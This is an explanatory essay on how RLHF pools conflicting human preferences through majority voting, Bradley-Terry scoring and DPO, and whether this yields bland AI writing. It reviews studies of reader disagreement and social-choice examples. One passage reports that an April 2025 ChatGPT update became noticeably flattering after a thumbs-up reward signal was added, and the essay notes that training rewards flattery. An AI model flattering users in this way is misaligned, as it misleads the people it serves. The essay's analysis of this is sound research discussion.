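# Pooled style preferences and the bland voice of AI assistants

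## How pooled comparisons shape an assistant's writing, and the charge against them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their writing style from human choices, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer trains the model to write more like the winners. The people choosing often disagree, so the developer has to turn many conflicting choices into one standard. Critics of AI prose argue that this pooling rewards writing that offends nobody and suppresses any voice that some readers love and others dislike. They say this is why so much AI text sounds alike.

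Suppose someone asks an assistant to describe a village railway station at dawn. A plain answer might be, "The first train leaves at 5:40. Two people are waiting, and the ticket office is shut." A lyrical answer might be, "The rails keep the last of the dark, and above them the signal lamp burns like a coal somebody forgot." A wry answer might be, "The station is open, in the sense that nobody has remembered to lock it." All three do what was asked. Some readers will like the plain answer best and find the lyrical one overwritten, while others will prefer the lyrical or the wry one. When a reader who prefers the wry answer has to choose between the other two, the choice shows only which one that reader minds less.

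In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, Nathan Lambert illustrates the same difficulty by showing students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asking which is better. Unlike an arithmetic problem, this question has no right answer that a program can check, and developers turn to people's preferences in such cases.

### From text predictor to assistant

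An assistant's training begins with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. It can continue a sermon or a forum argument in the right style, but it does not reliably answer a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Training methods have become much more elaborate since then, but this one still shows the parts most clearly.

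OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on some 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to answer prompts and gives it an initial style that comes from whoever wrote the examples.

An annotator is a person whom a developer pays or recruits to say which of two or more answers is better, and a comparison is one annotator's choice between two answers to the same prompt. The InstructGPT annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Other developers show two answers and let the annotator grade how much better one is, from "slightly better" to "much better". Lambert explains that developers usually reduce these grades to a binary signal before training, so a strong preference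 counts the same as a slight one.

When several annotators judge the same pair, the standard way to combine their judgments is a majority vote, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Diverging Preferences*. The resulting majority label records which response won but not by how much. If five annotators split three to two over the plain and lyrical versions of the station, the training data will be the same as if they had voted five to zero.

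Pooling can also happen without a vote. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each InstructGPT comparison, so there was nothing to vote on. The pooling happened in the next step, when OpenAI trained a single model to fit all the contractors' choices at once.

That model is the reward model. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the answer's score. To get from choices to scores, developers rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

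P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns the difference between them into the probability that A wins. That probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when A leads by 1, and 88 percent when A leads by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one and large when it scores far below.

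### Disagreement as noise

The formula assumes that each answer has one true quality. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this the answer's "latent strength" and describes annotators' choices as a noisy reflection of it. Under this assumption, people who choose the weaker answer have misread its quality.

If 60 percent of the choices on a pair go to the plain station and 40 percent to the lyrical one, every annotator could lean slightly toward plain and might choose differently on another day. Or six annotators in ten could always want plain while the other four always want lyrical. The first group would hardly notice if the assistant dropped lyrical writing altogether, but in the second, four readers in ten would lose the style they prefer. Bradley-Terry assigns both cases the same score gap, about 0.4. More data of the same kind may not help. *From RLHF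 to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview of preference learning, cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot recover a hidden mix of annotator types, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

Overall agreement rates do not settle whether annotators disagree because of noise or because their preferences differ. The annotators who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. Two annotators picked at random would agree about that often if 84 percent of people favoured the same answer on every pair, a pattern that noise could explain quite well. They would also agree about that often if everybody were unanimous on 45 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. In that case, more than half the pairs would have no answer that is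 better for everybody.

Some developers have gone further than voting and removed the disputed cases. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2, a large public set of human judgements from the chip company Nvidia, left out samples with high disagreement. The researchers restored those samples and trained reward models in the standard ways. The models scored one answer above the other by about as much when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even when the training data included every individual judgement instead of the majority label.

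The people who built the method knew this. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that, where annotators disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable". Their example, which did not involve style, was text that affects a minority group, whose members' judgements might deserve more weight.

### From scores to sentences

The last stage changes the writing itself. Researchers call the language model at this point a policy, meaning a distribution over possible answers: for the station prompt, so much probability on plain sentences, so much on lyrical ones. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability toward the high scorers. Left alone, this would drag the model toward whatever oddity the reward model happens to overrate, so developers add a penalty for straying from the starting model. The ideal result of the trade-off has a simple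 form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β·r)

Here r is the answer's score and β is the optimization strength, so a larger β means a harder push toward high-scoring answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) and most of the technical literature use β in the opposite sense, for the strength of the pull back toward the starting model.

Their paper also introduced a shortcut. Since the ideal policy follows from the scores, one can solve the equation for the scores instead. An answer's score is (1/β) times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so that term cancels. One can therefore write the chance that A beats B directly in terms of the policy and train the policy on the comparisons without a reward model. This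 method, direct preference optimization (DPO), is much simpler, but in its usual form it keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and its assumption of one true quality.

Lambert illustrates what this stage does to prose by comparing how two versions of the open model Tülu 3 answer the question of what RLHF is. The version trained only with supervised fine-tuning writes four ordinary paragraphs. The version also trained with DPO gives much the same information in numbered points, bold headings and separate lists of applications and challenges. Its answer is longer, even though the developers used a variant of DPO that controls for length. Lambert explains that models generally drift toward longer answers because training matches the average preferences of many annotators, and average users like answers that look complete, even if some users do not.

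Commercial assistants are also trained on signals other than pooled comparisons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The company also tests candidate models on a small share of users and looks at aggregate thumbs-up rates and side-by-side choices, so pooled taste can influence which model is released as well as how it writes. OpenAI wrote the post because an April 2025 update, which added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, made the model noticeably more flattering. It began withdrawing the update within days. Flattery is a different fault from blandness, but the episode suggests that changing whose approval counts can quickly alter an assistant's tone.

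Training recipes have changed again since then. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces a move from the single pipeline of 2022 to large-scale training on checkable problems in 2025, and then to recipes in which a developer trains several specialist models and merges their skills into one. Human comparisons are now one input among many. AI judges also supply some of the preferences, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much each contributes to the latest models. Any claim about how human annotators have affected a current assistant's prose is therefore uncertain.

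### The charge

"Aggregate preferences suppress quirks," Lambert writes in *Why AI writing is mid*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects. The essay argues that providers aim at an average user and build a few predictable personalities, while actual users probably disagree about what good writing is. It also gives four other causes: style ranks low among the things developers train for; good writing takes longer to read, and annotators who are paid by the item have reason to move on; training picks up easier signals instead, such as length and flattery; and developers train models to be neutral, while the best writers commit to an opinion. So even a leading holder of the view treats pooling as a partial cause. The cause Lambert describes also includes more than pooling, since a company that deliberately designs one predictable personality would suppress quirks without any annotators.

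A post on the blog of Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, describes how pooling judgements could favour bland writing. Idiosyncratic writing might get five out of five from one judge and two from another, while a sterile, hedged answer gets four from everybody. The post calls the resulting style the "Annotator Consensus Dialect". If the ratings are averaged, the sterile answer wins by 4 to 3.5. But most preference training uses comparisons, and in a comparison these two answers tie, because each judge prefers a different one and the strength of their preferences is not recorded. Whether pooling punishes a divisive answer therefore depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's conflicting judgements into one ranking, score or policy.

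The pseudonymous essayist Gwern has pressed the charge furthest, arguing in 2024 that writing fitted to everyone's taste may suit no one. Gwern added that training on the choices of better judges, such as professional editors or literary talent scouts, does not help, because there is no single taste for them to have. Training on a panel of editors still means training on an average, only of a different group. The mismatch with any one reader also grows as training selects harder for the average score. Among ordinary answers, the average score and one reader's own liking may go together quite well. But if training searches for the one answer in ten thousand that scores highest on average, it will probably not find the one that this reader would have liked best.

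Gwern's objection would apply even if annotators were careful and well paid, which makes it harder to answer than most complaints about training data. But its strength depends on how much individual preferences differ. If those differences account for a tenth of the variation in people's choices, a single style based on pooled preferences will suit most people tolerably.

### What "bland" means, and four premises

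"Bland" and "quirky" are too vague for this argument, so from here on, a bland answer is one that nearly everyone accepts and few would rank first. A distinctive voice is a style that some readers rank first and others dislike. Both definitions describe how readers' opinions are distributed, and neither implies that bland writing is bad. The Interconnects essay concedes that literary prose would be worse for most of what its author uses AI for. An answer that half of all readers love is popular rather than bland, so the plain answer in the station example is bland only if its own camp is small and the other two camps would settle for it.

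The claim that pooling produces the median style is so far only a metaphor. A median style exists only if styles can be ordered on a single scale, such as from terse to ornate. If they could, and each reader liked an answer less the further it lay from a favourite point, the median reader's favourite would win a majority vote against any other answer. But it is hard to say where a wry answer belongs on such a scale. Even if every style had a place, the median answer would be somebody's first choice, possibly many people's, and the critics are not complaining about that. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores is also not the same as finding a median.

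With the metaphor set aside, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Tastes split: readers differ about style in lasting ways, and their disagreement is more than haste or error.
2. The pooling rules, majority voting and Bradley-Terry scoring, favour the bland answer when tastes split.
3. Training amplifies that lead until the model writes in one voice.
4. This voice is the house style that readers complain about, the recurring habits of wording, rhythm and tone by which they recognize AI text.

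Each assumption behind the charge can fail while the others hold. If disagreement is mostly error, pooling is the right remedy, since errors tend to cancel. If tastes do split but one camp is much larger than the rest, the pooled winner may be that camp's distinctive voice rather than a bland one. And a bland answer with a slight lead need not crowd out the others unless training strongly favors the top-rated answer. If it did crowd them out, evaluation would do little to catch it. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on Gwern's website, points out that existing benchmarks look at each answer in isolation, so they don't penalize a model for writing the same way every time.

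The last premise may be the most awkward for the critics. People clearly complain of sameness. Gwern's note *Generative AI mode collapse* describes outputs that "start to sound the same", and Every's review of a new writing model, *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026), compares AI prose to a cover band that plays every song in the same arrangement. But these readers quickly recognize the style and find it grating, and an answer that nearly everyone accepts shouldn't grate on so many people.

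## Do readers really disagree about style?

When readers split evenly between the plain and the lyrical description of the station, the cause may be taste or carelessness. They may also all find the plain one clearer and the lyrical one more original, but half take "better" to mean clearer and half more original, in which case the developer needs to ask a more specific question.

A second round of voting would help show whether readers disagree because their tastes differ, because they clicked at random, or because they take "better" to mean different things. Readers who had clicked at random would often change their answers. Readers with a settled taste would mostly repeat theirs, but so would readers who always take "better" to mean "clearer", so the second round would also need separate questions about clarity and originality. In most studies of AI prose, each reader judges a pair only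 once.

### What κ can and cannot show

Researchers usually summarize agreement with a statistic called κ (kappa). Two people who choose by tossing coins will still agree half the time, and κ corrects for this:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is how often two readers agree, and P_e is how often they would agree by chance, given how often readers pick each option overall. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The InstructGPT annotators agreed 72.6 percent of the time, which would correspond to a κ of about 0.45 if both options were equally likely to win.

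In the station vote, two readers drawn at random agree about half the time, whether the votes split because of differing tastes, rushed answers or a vague question. A set of such votes would give a κ near zero in every case, so a low κ shows that readers disagree but not why.

κ can also be low when readers mostly agree. If 90 percent of readers chose the lyrical version of each passage, two readers would agree 82 percent of the time. But κ would be zero, because chance alone would produce the same 82 percent when preferences are that lopsided.

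### Trained and general readers

The most detailed evidence comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing to imitate one of 50 well-known authors in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt.

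Three of the writers and 19 general readers judged each pair. No writer judged their own work, and the general readers came from a pool of 516 college-educated people recruited online. None of the judges knew which excerpt was which. They chose the excerpt that was better written. For a separate question, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation that came closer to its style.

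The two groups reached opposite verdicts on quality. Trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 27 percent of the time and general readers about 57 percent. On closeness to the author's style, trained readers chose the AI 29 percent of the time, while general readers split almost evenly. (The published odds ratios for quality, 0.13 and 1.82, look more dramatic because they compare the odds of an AI win with the odds of a human win, which squares the ordinary odds.)

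Trained readers also agreed with each other more than general readers did. Among trained readers κ was 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality, and among general readers it was 0.10 and 0.08. These values imply that two trained readers agreed about 83 percent of the time on style and 77 percent on quality. Two general readers agreed about 55 percent of the time on either question, barely above the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

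Careless readers who click at random pull a group's result toward 50 percent. That can explain why the general readers leaned only slightly toward the AI, but not why they leaned the opposite way from the trained readers. The general readers did have less reason to be careful, since Chakrabarty and colleagues paid them about $15 an hour and paid the trained readers $75 for every ten quality comparisons. But every reader had to justify each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their reasons.

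The groups may also have understood the question differently, which is harder to rule out. The instructions for judging quality listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things to consider, and a reader could easily take that as a request for smooth prose. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares the reasons that trained and general readers gave. General readers often praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, while trained readers wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters.

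One pair included an AI imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte. A trained reader admired its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", while a general reader had to reread it and preferred the other excerpt for its simple language. The distinctive voice seems very much to have divided these readers, though the general reader also cited fluency and coherence, the qualities the instructions asked for.

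Trained readers, too, could make choices that don't match their own idea of good prose. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which of their preferred excerpts were written by AI. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had passed over more unusual writing.

### When the writing changes

In a second condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues further trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They paired the models' writing with imitations by the writers from the first condition, making 90 pairs. Three trained readers and 21 general readers judged each pair, and both groups now preferred the AI's writing.

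| AI excerpt and question | Trained readers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | κ, trained | κ, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only, style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Prompted only, quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Tuned on the author's books, style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Tuned on the author's books, quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The gap between trained and general readers on quality fell from about 30 percentage points to 12, probably because the extra training removed habits that trained readers disliked and general readers did not mind. Pangram's detection software identified 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as AI text, but only 3 percent of the tuned ones. In the prompted condition, the more AI-like the detector rated an excerpt, the less trained readers liked it, and clichés explained about 16 percent of that effect. General readers did not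 show this aversion. Much of the original split was therefore about how much readers minded the recognizable AI style, which is a narrower disagreement than one about what good prose is.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that the gap on quality shrank even more, from 38.7 points to 6.7, with no significant difference between the groups after tuning. The trained readers' κ values are the same in both papers, which suggests that both used the same judgments, so this is not a replication. The 2026 paper had only 131 general readers, with five per pair, and counted each group's majority verdict instead of its individual choices. In the sample of 516 general readers, the remaining 12-point gap is well beyond what chance would produce, so the larger sample is the better guide.

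The majority verdicts also make the trained readers look more united than they were. The readers chose the human excerpt over prompted AI in 73 percent of individual judgments but 83 percent of majority verdicts.

After tuning, the trained readers' κ for quality rose to 0.67, even though their overall preferences were split more evenly between the AI and the human writers. They agreed with one another about 84 percent of the time, sometimes preferring the AI and sometimes the human writer. They evidently shared a standard that went beyond spotting AI habits. That standard may have come partly from their education, since nearly all were graduate students of creative writing. All were also aged 25 to 35 and lived in the United States. Editors, poets or older novelists might share a different standard.

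General readers also agreed more than their κ suggests. Their κ for the style of the tuned excerpts was only 0.26, but they chose the AI 80 percent of the time, so two of them would agree about 77 percent of the time. For trained readers, agreement was 82 percent.

Neither paper directly tests whether readers prefer one voice over another. Every comparison set an AI imitation against a human imitation of the same author, with the same content. Readers never chose between Han Kang's voice and Junot Díaz's, or between a plain voice and a wry one. The results show which readers mind AI prose and when. The prompted excerpts came from 2024 models, so the size of the gap may be different for current assistants.

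### Two kinds of reader?

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for differences between individual readers. They combined five existing datasets, covering 1,471 stories and 101 annotators in total, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the mood varied. For each annotator, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two stories that person had rated higher. They then grouped the annotators by how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

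The sorting procedure produced two groups. Choices in the first, mainly lay readers, depended more on sentence complexity, vocabulary and ease of reading. Choices in the second, mainly critics and professional writers, depended more on the range of themes, the rhythm of sentences and changes in emotional tone. The groups closely matched readers' expertise, even though the procedure had no information about it.

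Unfortunately, the lay readers and the experts judged different texts. Sixty-eight business students made up most of the lay readers, and they rated film synopses of about 80 words. Some of the 13 critics and writers rated longer synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4, and the others rated stories from *The New Yorker* alongside AI stories. The students scored each synopsis on five scales, while the experts who read the *New Yorker* stories answered 14 yes-or-no questions about creativity.

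This matters because a feature can predict choices only if it varies among the texts. If the synopses in one dataset differ mostly in sentence length, sentence length will seem important to everyone who rated them. The two profiles may therefore partly reflect differences between the two sets of texts. The same problem affects the most striking contrast in the data. The business students preferred AI texts 58 percent of the time and the judges of the *New Yorker* stories only 2 percent, but the human texts in the two comparisons were also very different. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their division between experts and non-experts is approximate and depends on the dataset.

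Their profiles do resemble the reasons Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected from readers of the same pairs, with one group favoring ease of reading and the other favoring expression. This makes it more plausible that trained and general readers really differ. But dividing readers into two groups shows little about how much tastes vary within each, and 13 experts are too few to show the range of literary taste.

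### Passages and whole excerpts

Disagreement between two readers of the same book is easier to see in a study of translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) gave 15 keen readers the openings of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels in English, each in a published human translation and an AI translation. Two readers per book read about 8,000 words in both versions and said which they would rather continue. At least a day later, they compared the same text in passages of about 300 words.

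The two readers preferred the same version of the whole excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books. They agreed on 63.7 percent of passages, and on 79.5 percent of those where both saw a clear difference in quality. AC1, an agreement measure related to κ but less sensitive to lopsided choices, rises from −0.12 for whole excerpts to 0.36 for passages and 0.67 for passages with a clear difference.

The study is too small to establish that people share a sense of good sentences but differ over whole books. With only 15 books, 6 agreements are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 16 to 68 percent, and the rate for passages falls within that range.

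The readers' ratings support the same conclusion, though with a similar weakness. Pairs of readers largely agreed on how smooth the human translations were, but hardly at all on whether they wanted to keep reading the AI versions. Because readers were answering specific questions here, a vague idea of "better" is less likely to explain the difference. However, the two results differ in both the question asked and the type of translation, and readers agreed less about the AI translations in general.

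Beliefs about authorship may also have contributed to the disagreement. In 28 of 30 comparisons, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one, but they identified the AI version correctly in only 17. Two readers could disagree about a book partly because they had guessed differently about which translation was human.

The difference between passages and books, if it is real, matters for AI assistants because annotators usually compare short answers, while a regular user reads the same assistant's prose for months. A voice that seems slightly better in one paragraph may please one user and tire another over a few hundred pages. Agreement among annotators would then make users' tastes look more alike than they are.

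### Answers made up on the spot

Many annotators may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Survey researchers have known this for decades. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart.

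Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

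The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the text was identical. They judged that annotators had no real preference in 25 of them, had constructed a preference on the spot in another 14, and had a genuine preference in only one. These cases aren't representative, because the researchers picked them for their inconsistent scores. In four-fifths of the original 683 cases, the two scores were less than 15 points apart.

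None of this evidence is about literary style. PRISM contains general conversations with chatbots, and PluriHarms, the paper's other dataset, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. A greeting has little tone to like or dislike. Scoring an answer is also different from choosing between two. Someone might give an answer 54 one day and 87 the next and still always prefer it to a worse one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct than scoring, and that a person who chooses one of them in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably use.

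Their argument still applies to style in two ways. First, "better written" is at least as open to interpretation as "helpful", their own example of a word that annotators understand differently. Repeating the question will not reveal this, because a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently. Second, a general reader who meets an imitation of an unfamiliar novelist may well have no settled view of such prose and form one while reading. The reader's choice could then depend on the instructions, or on a liking for familiar-sounding text that most readers share. Even a reader who makes the same choice on a second look might choose differently years later.

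### How much of the variation is taste?

The κ values put a rough upper limit on how much individual taste explains readers' choices. When readers choose between two options, κ is approximately the share of the variation in their choices that depends on which pair they see. For general readers judging quality, this share was about 8 percent with prompted AI and 12 percent with tuned AI. The remaining nine-tenths or so combines individual taste, different readings of the question and chance, so taste could explain most of the disagreement among these readers or very little of it. For trained readers, the remainder was much smaller, between a third and three-fifths.

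The gap between trained and general readers is easier to measure. In a pool with equal numbers of each, a reader's group would explain about 9 percent of the variation in whether readers judged the prompted AI excerpt or the human one to be better written, and less than 2 percent with the tuned excerpts. These figures measure only each group's overall preference for AI or human writing, so they would miss a disagreement about, say, long sentences if those were equally common in AI and human writing. But they suggest that the best-documented division among readers is modest and depends heavily on what they are reading.

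The first premise has some support, though less than the critics assume. Trained and general readers differed systematically in their judgments of AI prose from 2024, and carelessness cannot explain the difference. There is no comparable evidence that readers form lasting groups that prefer plain, lyrical or wry prose, although the reasons people give for their choices make such groups plausible.

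The data that developers use for training usually cannot settle whether readers really disagree about style. Even when a dataset keeps every vote rather than only the majority label, if it drops the annotators' identities, nobody can check whether the people who chose the lyrical answer to one prompt also chose the lyrical answer to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same answer twice, so nobody can estimate how much of the disagreement is chance, either.

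A direct test would give the same readers plain, lyrical and wry answers to many different prompts, and repeat some of the comparisons weeks later. A partial test may already be possible, because Chakrabarty and colleagues have published each reader's judgments, with an average of about 18 per general reader and 51 per trained reader. If general readers who choose the simpler excerpt in one pair are no more likely than others to choose the simpler one in the next, then much of the apparent taste in their choices is probably chance.

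## What majority voting and Bradley-Terry scoring do with a split vote

Suppose readers do fall into lasting groups, some preferring plain prose, some lyrical and some wry. The argument against pooled preferences then depends on its second premise, that majority voting and Bradley-Terry scoring favour the bland answer when tastes split. Three drafts of the station description are enough to test this, because both rules use only the share of readers who prefer one draft to another.

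In Profile A, a hypothetical set of reader preferences, 40 percent of readers rank the lyrical draft first, the plain one second and the wry one last. Another 40 percent rank them in the reverse order. The other 20 percent rank the plain draft first and split evenly over which of the other two comes second.

Plain beats lyrical by 60 to 40 because the wry camp and the plain camp both pick it. Plain beats wry by the same margin, while lyrical and wry tie. An option that beats each rival head to head is a Condorcet winner. Here it is also a bland answer, since nobody ranks it last and only one reader in five ranks it first.

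Something similar seems to have happened in the 2007 French presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou came third in the first round with 18.57 percent of the vote and missed the run-off. Yet *Election by Majority Judgment* (Balinski and Laraki, 2011) cites polls from the weeks before the vote in which Bayrou would have beaten each of the other leading candidates head to head, by about 55 to 45 against Nicolas Sarkozy, who won the election, and about 57 to 43 against Ségolène Royal, the runner-up. The first-round result is only a rough guide to how many people liked Bayrou best, because 22 percent of his voters said they chose him for tactical reasons.

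The more distinctive voices people's preferences are split among, the better the bland answer does. Suppose ten equal camps each prefer a different distinctive voice and all rank the bland one second. When the bland answer is compared with any distinctive one, only the camp that favours that voice votes against it, so the bland answer wins every contest by 90% to 10% even though it is nobody's first choice.

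This assumes that people who love one distinctive voice would rather have plain prose than another distinctive voice, which may not be true. If the lyrical and wry camps in Profile A both rank plain last, plain loses each contest by 80 to 20. A bland answer wins as a compromise only if each camp prefers it to the other's favourite. Chakrabarty and colleagues' studies of AI prose leave open whether readers have this preference.

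### Why Bradley-Terry training ranks by Borda score

In Profile A, majority voting picks the bland draft. Bradley-Terry training, given unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, would rank the answers by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn rival. This average is called the answer's Borda score, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

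*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the result for training on human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof.

Training looks for the scores with the lowest average penalty. Take one answer, y, and raise its score r(y) slightly while leaving the others alone. The penalty then changes at a rate proportional to

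average over rivals z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)]

P(y beats z) is the share of people who prefer y to z, and σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the share that the scores predict. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) no longer helps, so the difference between these two shares, averaged over y's rivals, must be zero. The average predicted win rate of y therefore equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.

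Now consider how the predicted average depends on the score. An answer with score t has a predicted average win rate of

f(t) = average over all answers z of σ(t − r(z))

This function is the same for every answer, if each answer counts as tied with itself, and it strictly increases with t. So one answer has a higher Bradley-Terry score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Ernst Zermelo had found the central identity by 1929, in work on tournament results, before Bradley and Terry published their paper. One condition is that the best scores must be finite. If everyone preferred one draft to all the others, its score would grow without limit, so developers can add a small penalty for large scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof includes this penalty, which doesn't change the ranking.

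In Profile A, plain has a Borda score of 0.60, and lyrical and wry have 0.45 each. Bradley-Terry training would score plain about 0.4 above both. The Bradley-Terry scores exactly predict the three camps' combined votes, in which plain beats each of the other styles 60 to 40 and the other two tie. A developer who checked the fit would therefore find no sign that four readers in five preferred another style.

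The Borda score also comes directly from the rankings. With three drafts, each reader in effect gives one point to their first choice, half a point to their second and nothing to their third. A draft that everyone ranks second therefore scores the same as one that half of readers rank first and half rank last. If a few readers rank the compromise draft first instead of second, it moves ahead.

This is the basis of a long-standing complaint about Borda's rule, which Halpern and colleagues trace to an earlier book by Balinski and Laraki. The rule can favour bland options with broad but moderate acceptance over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki also object to rankings in general, because one voter may think highly of a second choice while another barely tolerates it. In an experiment they cite, run alongside the 2007 French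 election, voters graded every candidate from "excellent" to "to reject". A third of the voters had no single favourite, which a strict ranking could not have recorded.

### When a majority prefers a distinctive voice

The two rules agree in Profile A, but they can disagree when one camp is larger. In Profile B, 52 percent of readers rank lyrical first, 28 percent wry and 20 percent plain. As before, the lyrical and wry camps rank plain second, and the plain camp splits evenly between lyrical and wry for second.

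| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain against lyrical | 60–40 | 48–52 |
| Plain against wry | 60–40 | 72–28 |
| Lyrical against wry | 50–50 | 62–38 |
| Borda score, plain | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Borda score, lyrical | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Borda score, wry | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Winner of every majority contest | Plain | Lyrical |

Lyrical now wins both its contests and is the favourite of more than half of all readers. But plain still has the highest Borda score because it does so well against wry. The best Bradley-Terry fit puts plain about 0.08 above lyrical, which implies that plain would win their contest, the closest of the three, by 52 to 48, when it actually loses by that margin. With only one number per draft, no set of scores can match all three results.

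*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people. Three rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red wins under Borda's rule by seven points to six because nobody ranks it last.

Halpern and colleagues explain that when a developer keeps only majority labels, Bradley-Terry training instead ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. Because the labels leave out the margin, a narrow win counts as much as a unanimous one. In Profile B, lyrical beats both rivals, plain beats one and wry beats none, so lyrical comes first. Ramon Llull proposed a version of the rule in 1299, long before it was named after Copeland.

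The result holds if the label reflects the majority of all readers, but real panels are much smaller. HelpSteer2, the Nvidia dataset, has three to five annotators per pair. Suppose a new panel of five readers from Profile B votes on each comparison. By chance, the panel's majority would often differ from the population's, and plain would win 46 percent of its contests with lyrical and 86 percent of its contests with wry. Averaged across both rivals, plain would win 66 percent of its contests and lyrical 63 percent, so plain would still come first. A panel would need roughly 20 members before lyrical took the lead. With the small panels that developers use, majority labels may behave more like Borda's rule than like Copeland's.

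Profile B also shows that pooling doesn't always produce the median style. Suppose styles lie on a line from lyrical to wry, with plain in the middle, and readers prefer drafts closer to their favourite. The median reader's favourite then wins every majority vote, a result known as the median voter theorem. The median reader prefers plain prose in Profile A but lyrical prose in Profile B, where more than half of readers are at the lyrical end. In Profile B, Bradley-Terry scoring ranks plain prose, the middle of the line, above the median reader's more distinctive favourite.

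Without a common line, there may be no majority winner. Suppose three readers rank the drafts from best to worst. The first ranks them lyrical, plain, wry; the second wry, lyrical, plain; and the third plain, wry, lyrical. Two of the three prefer lyrical to plain, two prefer plain to wry, and two prefer wry to lyrical. Each draft wins one contest and loses one, and all three have the same Borda score. Neither rule favours the plain draft, and any difference between the trained scores would come from chance.

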